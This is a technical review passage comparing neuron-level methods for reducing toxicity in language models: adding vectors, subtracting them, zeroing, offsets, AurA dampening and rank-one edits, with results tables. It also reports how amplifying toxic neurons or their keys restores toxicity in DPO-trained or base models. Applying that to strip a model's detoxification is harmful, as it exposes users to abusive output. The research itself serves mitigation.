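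Schick and colleagues also checked their results with human raters, which Geva and colleagues did not. On 100 challenge prompts, Perspective classified 69% of GPT-2 XL's ordinary continuations as toxic, while the raters classified only 39% as toxic. With λ = 100, these shares fell to 31% and 19.7%, a drop of about half by both measures. The raters also found the self-debiased text slightly more fluent than the original, despite the 22% rise in perplexity. The 17% rise from adding vectors may therefore be harmless too, although adding vectors could damage text in ways that self-debiasing does not.

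### Why the automatic selection did so poorly

To select vectors automatically, Geva and colleagues joined each vector's top 30 tokens into one text and scored it with Perspective. They drew ten vectors at random from those scoring below 0.1. Toxic completions fell by only 10%, compared with 47% for the hand-picked set.

Many value vectors have lists of unrelated word fragments, which contain nothing rude and so score below 0.1. The automatic set was therefore probably close to a random sample of the model's vectors, and such a vector is unlikely to favour polite words over rude ones. In the toy model, the vector (0.5, 1) gives both words a static score of 1, so it leaves their odds unchanged at any coefficient.

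This makes the automatic set useful as a control. Forcing ten more or less arbitrary neurons to a coefficient of 3 disturbs the model, and the disturbance alone might make it swear less. The automatic set lowered the toxic share by 5.8 percentage points, about a fifth of the 27.7-point drop from the hand-picked set. Most of the hand-picked set's effect therefore seems to come from what its vectors promote. Several random draws from the same layers as the hand-picked vectors would make the comparison stronger, because a vector's effect may depend on its layer and length as well as the tokens it promotes.

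A better automatic rule would select vectors that oppose toxicity. Duan and colleagues tested something close to this on Qwen3-0.6B-Base by multiplying the positive coefficients of the most anti-toxic value vectors by ten, which reduced toxicity. Doing the same to toxic value vectors raised toxicity rapidly.

The hand-picked vectors may also work by reducing the activation of toxic neurons. Eight of the ten are in layers 14 to 18, so they change the residual stream that reaches neuron 770 in layer 19. If this change lowers the stream's dot product with that neuron's key vector, the neuron activates less. Geva and colleagues measured only the final text, so their results can't separate this effect from the direct promotion of polite words.

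### Subtracting a toxic vector from the stream

Lee and colleagues worked from the opposite side. At each step of generation they changed the residual stream x at the last layer to

x' = x - αu

where u is a toxic vector and α a scale. They tried three choices of u: the value vector of neuron 770, the first singular direction of their 128 toxic value vectors, and the toxicity probe. A larger α removes more toxicity but does more damage, so they chose each scale to bring perplexity close to that of their DPO-trained model. This makes the three results comparable with one another.

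The first version of the paper covered only GPT-2 Medium. The version Lee and colleagues presented at ICML 2024 adds Llama-2-7B in an appendix, where the single value vector belongs to neuron 5447 in layer 19.

| Vector subtracted | GPT-2 Medium toxicity | GPT-2 Medium perplexity | Llama-2-7B toxicity | Llama-2-7B perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.359 | 6.10 |
| Single value vector | 0.305 | 23.30 | 0.171 | 6.52 |
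| First singular direction | 0.268 | 23.48 | 0.246 | 6.50 |
| Toxicity probe | 0.245 | 23.56 | 0.256 | 6.52 |
| None, but trained with DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 | 0.138 | 6.59 |

F1 stayed within 0.002 of its starting value in all six subtractions. In GPT-2 Medium, toxicity fell by 33% with the single value vector and by 46% with the probe. In Llama-2, the single value vector had the larger effect, cutting toxicity by 52% compared with 29% for the probe. The order in GPT-2 Medium seems natural, because the probe and the singular direction combine information about many kinds of toxicity, while neuron 770 covers one group of words.

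The Llama-2 probe may be a poor direction, since its top tokens include "onderwerp", the Dutch word for "subject", and "face" alongside fragments of swearwords. This can't explain the weak result for the singular direction, whose top tokens ("hell", "ass", "bast", "dam", "eff", "sod" and "arse") are almost the same as those of neuron 5447. Subtracting the singular direction still left toxicity at 0.246, compared with 0.171 for the neuron. A short list of top tokens is evidently a poor guide to how well a subtraction will work.

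Lee and colleagues show some of GPT-2's predictions before and after subtracting neuron 770's vector. For the prompt "You are such a piece of", the five most likely next words were originally "sh\*t", "work", "trash", "garbage" and "a\*\*". After the subtraction, "work" came first and "sh\*t" second, while "trash" and "garbage" were no longer in the top five. Both words are also near the top of the vector's own token list, so the subtraction lowered the whole group.

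The obscenity was still the model's second most likely word. In these examples the continuation always starts with the most likely word, so swapping the top two was enough to turn an insult into "work. I've been working on this for a while". A small shift in scores can therefore greatly reduce measured toxicity. With random sampling, the model would still produce the obscenity some of the time.

### The cost in newer models

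Yang and colleagues repeated the subtraction with the probe in four models. The table converts their logarithms to ordinary perplexity.

| Model | Scale α | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0 | 0.545 | 21.8 |
| | 30 | 0.310 | 24.3 |
| | 40 | 0.250 | 28.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0.496 | 7.0 |
| | 2 | 0.335 | 15.2 |
| | 3 | 0.267 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 | 0.488 | 100 |
| | 3 | 0.260 | 250 |
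| | 5 | 0.251 | 282 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 0.507 | 5.8 |
| | 5 | 0.350 | 9.3 |
| | 7 | 0.319 | 13.9 |

Toxicity fell by 43% in GPT-2, close to the 46% reduction in Lee and colleagues' earlier experiment. The method also reduced toxicity in the newer models, but it harmed their language quality much more. Even at the smaller scale for each model, which Yang and colleagues describe as best preserving language quality, perplexity more than doubled in Llama and Gemma and rose by 60% in Mistral. Llama's increase looks modest on the logarithmic scale, where it goes from 1.94 to 2.72. DPO raised Llama's perplexity almost as much, to 14.7, so subtraction is not the only method that causes this damage.

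Llama-2-7B, by contrast, lost little in Lee and colleagues' test, so the age of the model is not the whole explanation. Differences between the two teams' probes or scales may also matter. In Gemma, raising the scale from 3 to 5 lowered toxicity by only another 0.009, so the probe could not remove most of the toxicity that remained.

### Controlling toxicity and causing it

Subtraction at the last layer has a simple effect on the vocabulary. Every token's score changes by

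-α e_w · u

which is the token's static score under u, multiplied by -α. Only the final normalisation and the output matrix come after this point. The normalisation rescales the changes from one context to the next, but the tokens that lose most are always those that u promotes most.

Gehman and colleagues tried a similar approach in 2020 without looking inside the model. Their "vocabulary shifting" learned from labelled text how strongly each token is associated with toxicity, then added a fixed bonus to the scores of non-toxic tokens. With the smallest GPT-2, the share of toxic prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 88% to 80%. This measure is stricter than an average toxicity score, so the result doesn't show that subtraction works better. The effect of vocabulary shifting isn't evidence about which neurons cause toxicity, and last-layer subtraction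 changes the scores in much the same way.

To see what the subtraction does to a particular neuron's contribution, write the stream as x = r + mv. Here mv is what neuron 770 added and r is everything else. Subtracting αv gives

r + (m - α)v

whereas zeroing the neuron leaves r, if one ignores the neuron's influence on later layers. The two agree only when the coefficient m happens to equal α.

If the toxic neuron fired with a coefficient of 1.5 and raised the insult's probability from 1% to 9%, subtracting the toy vector (1, 0.5) with α = 1.5 brings it back to 1%. The subtraction has the same effect if the neuron was silent and an attention layer raised the probability to 9%. If nothing raised the probability, the subtraction lowers it from 1% to 0.1%. The final text improves in each case, so we can't infer from an improvement whether the neuron was responsible.

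Lee and colleagues plotted GPT-2's residual streams at layer 19 for the challenge prompts, and some of them did not activate neuron 770 at all. Subtracting the neuron's vector also raised perplexity on Wikipedia articles by 7%, although the neuron should be mostly inactive on such text. This suggests that the subtraction does more than cancel the neuron's own output.

Subtraction can also remove less toxicity than zeroing. Neuron 770 writes to the residual stream in layer 19, and four more layers read the result before the subtraction. Anything toxic that those layers computed from it stays in the stream, except for any part that lies along the subtracted vector.

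Separate evidence indicates that MLP layers are an important source of obscenities. Lee and colleagues took 295 prompts for which GPT-2's most likely next word was "sh\*t" and applied the vocabulary projection after every attention and MLP layer. The steps that raised the word's probability most were all MLP layers. This result does not identify which neurons in those layers are responsible.

More generally, a successful edit is weak evidence of where a behaviour comes from. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), a study of edits to a model's factual knowledge, points out that such experiments don't show whether the same change could be achieved elsewhere in the network. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives an example from Alpaca-7B, whose attention layers contain 1,024 units called heads. Wang and Veitch used probes to choose the 16 heads whose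 outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. A simple shift of these heads' outputs made the model more truthful and clearly beat the same kind of shift in random sets of 16. Taken alone, this result suggests that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The random sets often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning across all the attention layers. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five of them were each enough alone. The chosen heads had done better earlier because the simple edit was weak.

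In the ten-vector experiment, the automatically graded vectors did poorly at a coefficient of 3. The truthfulness example suggests that they might do much better with coefficients chosen for each one, including negative ones, although truthfulness is a different behaviour from swearing and a trained edit has more freedom than the subtraction of a fixed vector. The poor results therefore don't show that the hand-picked neurons have a special role in controlling toxicity.

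Lee and colleagues' result shows that many offensive words share a direction in GPT-2 Medium's vocabulary space, and that subtracting this direction does not do much harm to ordinary prose. The words could instead have lain in unrelated directions, or so close to harmless words that no single subtraction could separate them. However, the experiment lacks a control that subtracts an unrelated vector, scaled to give the same perplexity, to show how much toxicity falls from disturbance alone.

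To test whether the toxic neurons are the source of the toxicity, one has to remove only what they add. Duan and colleagues zeroed the 500 most toxic value vectors in GPT-2 Medium, and toxicity fell by 0.08, compared with the 0.15 drop that Lee and colleagues got by subtracting one vector. The scorers and text lengths differ, but one would expect this gap if the subtracted vector's direction carries toxicity from many sources besides the neurons most closely aligned with it.

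## Silencing the toxic value vectors themselves

Zeroing a neuron's coefficient removes only what that neuron adds to the residual stream, so it tests more directly than subtraction whether the toxic neurons produce the toxicity. In GPT-2 Medium, zeroing between 100 and 2,000 toxic neurons removed 4% to 30% of the measured toxicity. In a study of the multilingual model mGPT, changing only 36 neurons removed 82%. That study lowered the coefficients by a fixed amount instead of zeroing them, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

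### Storing a coefficient edit in the weights

A neuron adds its value vector v_i times its coefficient m_i to the stream. If we multiply the coefficient by a constant s, we get

(s m_i) v_i = m_i (s v_i)

Using software to dampen a value vector's contribution while the model runs has the same effect as shortening the vector itself and leaving its coefficient unchanged. Later layers receive the same residual stream in both cases, so the two models produce the same text. An engineer can therefore test a dampening factor at run time and, if it works, multiply the value vector by it once and save the edited model, which needs no extra software.

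Silencing 100 neurons in GPT-2 Medium this way sets 102,400 weights to zero, about 0.03% of the model. Scaling a vector by a nonzero s can be reversed by dividing by s, but zeroing it can't be undone without a saved copy.

The equivalence also holds in gated models, whose MLP output is still a sum of coefficients times value vectors.

This requires s to be the same for every input. Rescaling the value vector cannot, for example, zero a coefficient only when it is positive, because that edit depends on the input.

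Scaling the key vector is also a different operation, since the key acts inside the nonlinear function. If the dot product of key and stream is 0.5, GELU gives a coefficient of 0.35. Multiplying the key by ten raises the dot product to 5 and the coefficient to 5.0, more than fourteen times as large. If the dot product is -0.25, the same change shrinks the coefficient from -0.10 to -0.02. Enlarging a key in GPT-2 therefore strengthens a neuron when it fires and brings its coefficient close to zero when the dot product is well below zero.

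### Zeroing, averaging, overwriting and offsetting

Researchers use several edits that sound alike but affect the text differently. The earlier toy model shows how they differ. Its toxic value vector is (1, 0.5), and the insult has a probability of 1% when the neuron adds nothing. The table gives the insult's probability when the neuron fires with a coefficient of 1.5 and when it is idle with a coefficient of -0.1.

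| Edit | Neuron's contribution | Insult when firing | Insult when idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | m v | 8.7% | 0.86% |
| Scale by 0.5 | 0.5 m v | 3.0% | 0.93% |
| Zero | 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Replace coefficient by its mean, -0.05 | -0.05 v | 0.93% | 0.93% |
| Overwrite v with the harmless vector u = (0, 1) | m u | 0.23% | 1.1% |
| Add an offset of -5 to the coefficient | (m - 5) v | 0.005% | 0.0005% |

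Scaling down the neuron weakens its effect both when it fires and when it is inactive. Zeroing it removes the effect entirely, which helps when the neuron fires but makes the insult slightly more likely when it is inactive, because the small negative coefficient was lowering the insult's probability.

Replacing the coefficient with its mean keeps the neuron's average contribution and removes only its response to the input. This avoids shifting the residual stream by an amount that did not occur in training. To store the edit in the weights, an engineer would delete the value vector v and add the mean coefficient times v to the layer's bias, a constant vector that the layer adds to its output for every token. GPT-2's MLP layers have such a bias, but Llama's do not. A related method patches in mean coefficients from a DPO-trained model instead.

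Overwriting a toxic value vector keeps the neuron's coefficient but changes what the neuron writes. The neuron still activates in contexts where swearing is likely, but it now promotes polite words, so overwriting can lower the probability of an insult further than deletion can.

The offset has by far the largest effect, and it works whether or not the neuron fires. An offset of γ leaves the neuron's own contribution in the residual stream and adds the constant vector γ v_i. A negative γ therefore subtracts a toxic vector from the stream inside the MLP layer.

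### Zeroing the vectors closest to the probe

Duan and colleagues tested suppression on GPT-2 Medium and Qwen3-0.6B-Base. While the models continued the challenge prompts, they multiplied the coefficients of the value vectors closest to the toxicity probe by factors from 0 to 0.8. Even zeroing the coefficients of the 500 closest vectors lowered the average Detoxify score by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen3.

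In their 2025 preprint, Duan and colleagues report a toxicity score of 0.480 for unedited GPT-2, so zeroing 500 vectors removed about a sixth of its toxicity. The larger Qwen3 base models start between 0.45 and 0.47. If the smallest one starts at a similar score, it lost less than a tenth of its toxicity. Duan and colleagues report suppression results only for GPT-2, where toxicity stayed high or even rebounded as they suppressed more vectors.

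A rebound is odd if every vector on the list promotes toxic words. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) explain it in *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, a workshop paper by the team behind *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. They zeroed neurons in GPT-2 Medium, using the same probe, prompts and Perspective scorer as Lee and colleagues. They first chose the neurons with the highest cosine similarity to the probe, then repeated the experiment but skipped neurons whose coefficients were negative on average.

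| Neurons zeroed | Toxicity | Change | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | | 21.70 | 0.193 |
| Top 100 | 0.403 | -11% | 21.99 | 0.192 |
| Top 200 | 0.405 | -11% | 22.41 | 0.192 |
| Top 1,000 | 0.436 | -4% | 27.34 | 0.184 |
| Top 100 with positive coefficients | 0.384 | -15% | 21.78 | 0.193 |
| Top 200 with positive coefficients | 0.366 | -19% | 21.83 | 0.193 |
| Top 1,000 with positive coefficients | 0.320 | -29% | 30.04 | 0.191 |
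| Top 2,000 with positive coefficients | 0.319 | -30% | 29.07 | 0.189 |

Zeroing ten times as many neurons without the filter undid more than half of the benefit. Most of the top 100 neurons have slightly negative average coefficients, so zeroing them removes a weak push away from toxicity. These small effects on the odds multiply. In the toy model, zeroing fifteen idle neurons raises the insult's odds as much as switching on one toxic neuron at 1.5. A long list of toxic-looking vectors can therefore include more neurons that reduce toxicity than neurons that cause it.

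With the filter, toxicity falls steadily up to 1,000 neurons and then stops falling, which may be because the filter has to go so far down the ranking. About 87% of GPT-2 Medium's neurons have negative coefficients. If that share is similar throughout the ranking, finding 2,000 positive ones means going through about 15,000 neurons. By then the cosine similarity should be near 0.03, as expected for vectors unrelated to toxicity.

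Perplexity also rises unevenly as more neurons are zeroed. Zeroing 200 positively firing neurons removed 19% of the toxicity and raised perplexity by less than 1%, which is worthwhile if 19% is enough. Zeroing 1,000 removed another ten percentage points but raised perplexity by 38%. Neurons that fire positively on average seem to matter a lot for ordinary text, whatever words their vectors promote.

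The filter is still crude, because averaging can miss a neuron that fires only just before an obscenity. Zeroing only the positive coefficients, token by token, would avoid both this error and the rebound, although rescaling value vectors could not build that edit into the weights. The 30% reduction is the most that this selection method achieved, and toxic neurons in GPT-2 may contribute more.

This problem with zeroing is worse in gated models, because their negative coefficients can be large. Zeroing the toy neuron at a coefficient of -2.86 would raise the odds of the insult about seventyfold. The gains and losses from zeroing will largely cancel unless toxic neurons mostly have positive coefficients when the model is about to output a swear word. Such cancellation would fit the smaller effect in Qwen3, but two models aren't enough to establish the cause.

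### Why amplification works so much better

When Duan and colleagues amplified the same vectors tenfold, toxicity rose quickly in both Qwen3 and GPT-2. They take the contrast with suppression as a sign that toxicity doesn't reside in these vectors alone.

The amplification experiment shows that strong activity in these neurons is sufficient to produce toxic text. However, most of the measured toxicity remains when the neurons are zeroed, so their activity is not necessary for it and other causes can produce it.

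Redundancy can hide a neuron's effect. Suppose the toy insult has a probability of 10% when neither of two toxic neurons fires, and each neuron multiplies its odds by 9.5. When both fire, the probability is 91%. Zeroing one lowers it to 51%, so a model that always picks the more likely word still writes the insult. The test would then show no effect for either neuron, although zeroing both brings the probability back to 10%. Many weaker contributions can also add up to the same effect as a second toxic neuron.

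Part of the asymmetry also comes from the experimental design, because zeroing changes a coefficient m by -m, whereas multiplying it by ten changes it by +9m. For example, a neuron with a coefficient of only 0.2 might raise the insult's probability from 1% to 1.35%. Zeroing the coefficient returns the probability to 1%, a drop almost too small to measure. Multiplying the coefficient by ten raises the probability to 17%, so a minor contributor can look like a major one.

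Yang and colleagues object to an earlier experiment on a DPO-trained GPT-2, in which Lee and colleagues restored toxicity by multiplying the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten. They argue that this drives the neurons far beyond their normal activity, much as adding a toxic vector to the residual stream would. But in their own results, doubling the keys raised toxicity from 0.208 to 0.487, above the 0.453 of the model before DPO, and multiplying them by five raised it to 0.555. Multiplying them by ten gave a lower toxicity of 0.458, and perplexity jumped to 37.3, so the text was probably becoming incoherent. A few toxic neurons can evidently cause a lot of toxicity without tenfold scaling, at least in that model.

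Duan and colleagues also amplified only positive coefficients, so every change pushed towards toxic words, but they describe no such restriction for the suppression experiment. Zeroing a negative coefficient would push towards toxic words, which is the opposite of the intended effect. A fairer comparison would double the positive coefficients in one run and zero the same ones in another. The changes would then be equal in size and opposite in sign, so any remaining asymmetry would have to come from the rest of the model.

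### Thirty-six neurons in seventeen languages

Li and colleagues got a much larger reduction from far fewer neurons. They wanted to know why DPO with English examples also makes a model less toxic in other languages, and suspected that the languages share toxic neurons. They tested this with the 36 neurons in mGPT that passed both their probe ranking and coefficient filter.

Many of the 36 vectors promote related words from several languages. Neuron 5794 in layer 3 promotes "porn" and "sex" along with words such as the Malay "seks" and Arabic and Russian terms for sexual content. These neurons also had positive average coefficients on toxic prompts in many of the 17 languages tested, although they were selected using only English text.

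Li and colleagues tested whether the neurons influence the output by adding an offset to the neurons' coefficients at every token. Offsets of +5 on four neurons with sexual themes turned harmless text obscene. The unedited model continued the prompt "I want to" with "be a doctor", while the edited one produced a crude sexual phrase. The same offsets had similar effects with Chinese, French and Spanish versions of the prompt.

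The main test applied negative offsets to all 36 neurons, about 0.02% of the model's total. The prompts came from RTP-LX, which has about 1,000 prompts either translated from RealToxicityPrompts or written for a particular language. The average Perspective toxicity score across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032.

This shows convincingly that a few vectors can control toxicity in many languages at once. The claim that the neurons "directly contribute to toxic text generation" needs more support, because a negative offset makes toxic words less likely whether or not the neurons were promoting them.

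The side effects are also unclear. Li and colleagues measured the fluency of their DPO-trained models but reported only toxicity for the offsets. Several of the 36 vectors have no recognisable toxic theme. One promotes single capital letters, and another promotes "dreams", "love" and "magic". Neuron 7176 in layer 13, which they label as sexual content, promotes ordinary words for women and girls in many languages, including "femmes", "vrouwen" and "kvinnor". A constant push against that vector should make the model less likely to mention women at all, and a toxicity score would not measure that damage.

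### What could explain the different results

The experiments differ in several ways at once. The table compares them with each other and with Lee and colleagues' subtraction of neuron 770's value vector.

| Study | Model | Edit | Scorer | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | GPT-2 Medium | zero top 500 | Detoxify | 0.480 | about 0.40 | -17% |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Medium | zero top 200 | Perspective | 0.453 | 0.405 | -11% |
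| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Medium | zero top 200 with positive coefficients | Perspective | 0.453 | 0.366 | -19% |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2 Medium | subtract one vector | Perspective | 0.453 | 0.305 | -33% |
| Li and colleagues | mGPT | negative offset on 36 | Perspective | 0.175 | 0.032 | -82% |

The scorer is an unlikely explanation, because zeroing had modest effects under both Detoxify and Perspective, and the offset study also used Perspective. The prompts matter somewhat more, because mGPT's starting score was much lower. Its toxicity fell by 0.143 in absolute terms, hardly more than the 0.133 drop Yang and colleagues got by zeroing 1,000 positively firing neurons in GPT-2. But mGPT ended at 0.032, with little toxicity left to remove, while GPT-2 ended at 0.320, so the percentage reductions better show how thoroughly each edit worked.

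The choice of neurons explains a small part of the gap between 11% and 82%. Li and colleagues used only neurons with positive average coefficients. When Yang and colleagues tried the same kind of filter in GPT-2, the result for 100 neurons improved from 11% to 15%, so the filter is worth using.

The type of edit has a larger effect, and we can compare two types within GPT-2. Subtracting neuron 770's vector from the residual stream removed 33% of the toxicity, whereas zeroing 200 positively firing toxic neurons, which probably included neuron 770, removed 19%. Both experiments used the same prompts and scorer, and their reported baselines match. The subtraction raised perplexity more, to 23.3 compared with 21.8, so some of its advantage may come from disturbing the model more.

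It makes sense that a negative offset outperforms zeroing, because zeroing only removes what the neuron was adding, while a negative offset can cancel that and then add the opposite of its value vector. mGPT uses GELU, so its unedited coefficients never fall below -0.17. A negative offset as large as the positive one, which was 5, would put a selected neuron's coefficient below that minimum on any token where it was normally under 4.8. The effects of the 36 vectors also add up, and offsets in the early layers change the inputs to toxic neurons in later layers.

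The model could still account for part of the difference. mGPT has to cover dozens of languages with 1.3 billion parameters, which might force it to reuse a few neurons for the same theme in all of them. If so, its toxicity would be more concentrated than GPT-2's, and zeroing a few neurons would remove more of it. The published results can't separate this possibility from the effect of the offset, because the two studies used different models and different edits. Zeroing the same 36 neurons in mGPT would show how much of the 82% comes from removing their own output. Adding offsets to 36 positively firing neurons in GPT-2 would show how much the edit achieves in a model where zeroing does little.

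## Selecting neurons by their response to toxic text, then dampening or rewriting them

A token list shows which words a neuron promotes but not when the neuron fires. Several methods instead run toxic and harmless text through a model, find the neurons that respond differently to the two, and weaken or rewrite them. AurA, the best-known of these methods, roughly halved toxicity in several models of about 7 billion parameters. It adjusted a large part of every MLP layer, so its success doesn't show that toxicity is concentrated in a few neurons.

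### How AurA scores and dampens a neuron

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, treated each neuron as a toxicity detector. They ran 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences from a Jigsaw dataset through each model and recorded each neuron's highest response to any token in each sentence. They then measured how well this maximum separates the two groups, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic sentence gets a higher response than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

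Suppose a neuron's peak responses are 3 and 1 for two toxic sentences, and 2 and 0 for two harmless ones. The toxic sentence has the higher peak in three of the four toxic-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

AurA leaves a neuron alone if its AUROC is 0.5 or less. Otherwise it multiplies the neuron's response by

α = 2(1 - AUROC)

An AUROC of 0.75 gives a factor of 0.5, and an AUROC of 0.95 gives 0.1. The factor approaches 1 as the AUROC approaches 0.5, so a neuron just above the threshold hardly changes. The smallest factors in the models Suau and colleagues tested were between about 0.2 and 0.3, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.9.

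The formula sets both the strength of the edit and the number of neurons, so neither needs tuning. The edit can also be made permanent by multiplying one row of a weight matrix, and its bias if it has one, by α.

### What AurA counts as a neuron

Suau and colleagues use "neuron" more broadly than the value-vector studies do, to mean any output of a linear layer outside the attention blocks, measured before any nonlinear function. In GPT-2 XL, these neurons are the dot product k_i · x for each hidden unit and each coordinate of the MLP layer's final output. In gated models, they also include the second dot product, w_i · x. This gives 384,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, about 1.05 million in Mistral-7B and 2.46 million in Falcon-40B.

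Dampening k_i · x acts on the neuron's key, not its value vector. With a factor of 0.5, a dot product of 3 becomes 1.5, so the coefficient after GELU is 1.4 instead of 3.0. A dot product of -2 becomes -1, and the coefficient goes from -0.05 to -0.16. AurA therefore weakens a neuron that fires strongly but can slightly increase the magnitude of an idle neuron's negative coefficient. In a gated model, each of the two dot products has its own factor, and their effects multiply. If both factors are 0.5, a coefficient of -2.86 shrinks to about -0.61.

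The final outputs correspond even less closely to individual value vectors, because dampening one coordinate of a layer's output shrinks that component of every value vector in the layer (14,336 vectors in Mistral-7B). Part of an improvement from AurA can therefore come from a change that dampening selected value vectors could not reproduce.

### Toxicity and language quality after AurA

Suau and colleagues used 5,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts instead of the challenge prompts. They generated 25 continuations of each and reported the probability that at least one was toxic. They scored the text with an open classifier built on the language model RoBERTa to avoid Perspective's unannounced updates. They also tested zeroing neurons, and for each model they chose the number of neurons that lowered toxicity most while raising perplexity by less than 2.

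| Model | Toxicity before | After AurA | After zeroing | Perplexity before | After AurA | After zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.382 | 0.289 | 0.348 | 29.07 | 28.11 | 28.90 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.180 | 0.346 | 9.00 | 9.52 | 8.99 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 | 0.243 | 0.389 | 7.39 | 7.63 | 7.38 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.187 | 0.290 | 5.98 | 6.32 | 6.04 |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 | 0.240 | 0.341 | 5.72 | 5.98 | 5.78 |
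| Llama-2-7B | 0.379 | 0.218 | 0.131 | 5.98 | 7.96 | 7.92 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.173 | 0.103 | 6.24 | 6.96 | 6.78 |

AurA lowered toxicity in all seven models, by 24% in GPT-2 XL and by 54% in Mistral-7B. On GPT-2 XL it also did better than DExperts, which steers the model with two additional fine-tuned models and scored 0.321.

Zeroing did little in the five ungated models but beat AurA in the two gated ones, Llama-2 and Mistral. This is surprising, since large negative coefficients ought to make zeroing less reliable in gated models. The selection method may explain the result. A gate can respond strongly to toxic text whether the resulting coefficient is positive or negative, so ranking gates by their response can also find neurons that promote obscenities through negative coefficients. Ranking value vectors by direction puts these neurons at the opposite end of the list. Suau and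 colleagues suggest that the architecture matters but do not settle why.

The averages also don't show that the effect was weaker on toxic prompts. In Mistral-7B, toxicity fell from 0.283 to 0.088 after non-toxic prompts, but only from 0.738 to 0.486 after toxic ones. In GPT-2 XL, toxicity after toxic prompts fell only slightly, from 0.751 to 0.679.

AurA stayed effective against most instructions to be offensive. Telling Falcon-7B-instruct "Complete the text, but don't say anything nice" raised its toxicity from 0.385 to 0.684, and AurA lowered it to 0.272. AurA was much less effective against an instruction to write like a "combative, unethical, and foolish person", lowering toxicity only from 0.767 to 0.697. Suau and colleagues think the Jigsaw sentences may not capture what it means to be unethical or foolish, in which case the selection would miss the relevant neurons.

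Human raters confirmed that AurA reduces toxicity, but they also found a loss of coherence that perplexity does not fully capture. For each model, they compared continuations of 100 prompts with and without AurA. On average, they judged the AurA version less toxic in 35% of cases and the original less toxic in 14%. They judged the AurA version less coherent in 32% of cases and more coherent in 14%. For Llama-2, it was less coherent in half of cases.

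Factual recall also got worse. Falcon-7B's score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, dropped from 38.2% to 22.7%. Part of the drop came from wordier answers that failed the exact-match test, but about 9 points remained when Suau and colleagues also accepted partial matches. The average over five reasoning and knowledge tests fell by only 2.4 points, which understates the loss on TriviaQA.

### How many outputs matter

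AurA changes every output with an AUROC above 0.5. Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025) made related measurements on a Mistral model in *Redefining Experts* and found that 23% of neurons pass this threshold. If the share is similar in Suau and colleagues' set-up, AurA adjusts about 240,000 outputs in Mistral-7B, although most only slightly. The success of such a broad intervention is compatible with toxicity being spread widely through the MLP layers.

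Suau and colleagues give better evidence about concentration in a comparison on MPT-7B, which has 655,360 eligible outputs. They varied both which neurons they edited and how they edited them.

| Edit | Outputs changed | Reduction in toxicity | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | all with AUROC above 0.5 | not reported | from 5.98 to above 1,000 |
| Zero | best number | 1.1-fold | +0.06 |
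| Multiply all by the same factor | all with AUROC above 0.5 | not reported | from 5.98 to above 1,000 |
| Multiply all by the same factor | best number | 2.3-fold | +0.92 |
| AurA | all with AUROC above 0.5 | 1.8-fold | +0.34 |

The best uniform edit halved the selected outputs and reduced toxicity by 57%. Halving worked better than zeroing for selections of up to about 4,000 outputs, or 0.6% of the total. Halving the same numbers of randomly chosen outputs raised perplexity and left toxicity almost unchanged. The selection therefore finds a small minority of outputs that matter for toxicity.

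Even so, the intervention involved thousands of outputs, far more than a handful of toxic neurons, and over 40% of the toxicity remained. The result suggests that some parts of the MLP layers contribute much more to toxicity than others, but that no small group is responsible for most of it.

*SGM* (Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen, 2025) extended the method to models that read images as well as text. It applied the same formula to MLP layers that process the combined image and text, but only to neurons above a chosen AUROC threshold. The average share of harmful responses fell from 45.0% to 4.5%. The test covers fraud, malware and illegal activity as well as hate speech, so it mostly measures whether a model helps with harmful requests and is weak evidence about offensive wording.

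### Activation differences and rank-one edits

In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) locate toxicity by comparing a model's activations on toxic and neutral prompts. They introduce two methods, Meow2X and TRNE, that use these differences to select layers and neurons. They then suppress the selected components either by scaling them while the model runs or by making small changes to the weights, with no further training.

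In its simplest form, an activation difference is a neuron's average coefficient on toxic prompts minus its average on neutral ones. It can rank neurons quite differently from the AUROC. For example, a neuron that stays at 0 except in one toxic sentence in ten, where it jumps to 8, has an average difference of 0.8. That is large for a GPT-2 neuron, but its AUROC is only 0.55 because it is 0 on the other nine toxic sentences, just as it is on neutral ones. AurA would multiply it by 0.9, leaving it nearly intact. A neuron that promotes one particular slur might well behave like this, so the difference is better at finding specialised neurons, though a few extreme values distort it more easily.

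The weight changes that Beniwal and Singh make are rank-one edits. Such an edit adds to a weight matrix the product of one column vector and one row vector, which changes the matrix's output for one chosen input pattern. Let V be the matrix whose columns are a layer's value vectors, and let c be the list of coefficients that the neurons have in some toxic context. The layer's output is then Vc. To replace it with a harmless output t, the most basic rank-one edit is

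V' = V + (t - Vc) cᵀ / (c · c)

Multiplying V' by c gives exactly t. For a different list of coefficients d, the edit changes the output by (t - Vc)(c · d) / (c · c). It therefore has no effect on contexts whose coefficients are at right angles to c, and a larger effect on contexts whose coefficients are more closely aligned with c.

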